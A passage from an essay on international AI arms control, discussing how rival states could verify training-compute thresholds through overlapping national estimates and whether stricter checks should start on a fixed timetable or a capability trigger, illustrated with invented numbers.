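History suggests that rivals sometimes don't need to accept the same evidence. Coe and Vaynman found that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only the construction of large warships, because each navy could count the others' ships through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, so each government relied on its own evidence.

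Overlapping national estimates could work similarly for the amount of computing used in training. Suppose stricter checks begin at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A declares that its largest training run used between 2.0 and 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and B's analysts independently estimate between 2.5 and 4.0 × 10²⁶. The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 2.8 × 10²⁶, which is above the trigger, so the checks could begin even though neither side accepts the other's method.

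A could prevent this by declaring between 1.5 and 2.3 × 10²⁶, so that the ranges no longer overlapped. It would hesitate if B could see enough to expose the lie. B could plausibly see that much of a large data center, but not of an internal model's hacking skills or the pace of automated research. B could still respond to its own evidence by suspending its promises or speeding up its program, but it could not send inspectors into A's laboratories.

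A fixed timetable avoids the problem by starting stricter checks on agreed dates, whatever AI can do by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at the start of any year from 2028 to 2032. Each year of strict checks before it arrives does 10 units of harm, and each year without them afterwards does 100. Starting the checks in 2028 would mean two unneeded years on average, or 20 units of harm. An accurate trigger that both sides accepted at once would do no harm, but every year of argument about it would do 100 units. The timetable does less harm if the argument would last more than about ten weeks, less time than OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach.

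The result depends on how much loss the checks cause. If each unneeded year of checks caused a loss of 40 units, the best timetable would start in 2029 and lose 68 units. The dispute would then have to last about eight months before the timetable became the better choice.

A government that doubts the danger also has less reason to promise inspections on a fixed date than to promise them if the danger proves real. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, would expect both promises to fail, because he thinks China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states with opposed aims can still reach an agreement if monitoring catches cheating quickly without exposing other military secrets. Nobody has shown that monitoring of AI can do both.

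Some cooperation can begin before rival states trust each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert channel requires the two countries only to recognize that they share vulnerabilities.

The parties could set a fixed date for stricter checks to begin unless both governments agreed that AI was still well below the trigger. A state that wanted more time would have to persuade its rival, so it would have a reason to open its tests and keep good records. The treaty could start before the two states trusted each other, and a state could earn lighter checks by building that trust. But if the dangerous capability arrived before the date, the inspecting state would have to wait unless it had evidence that the other side accepted.
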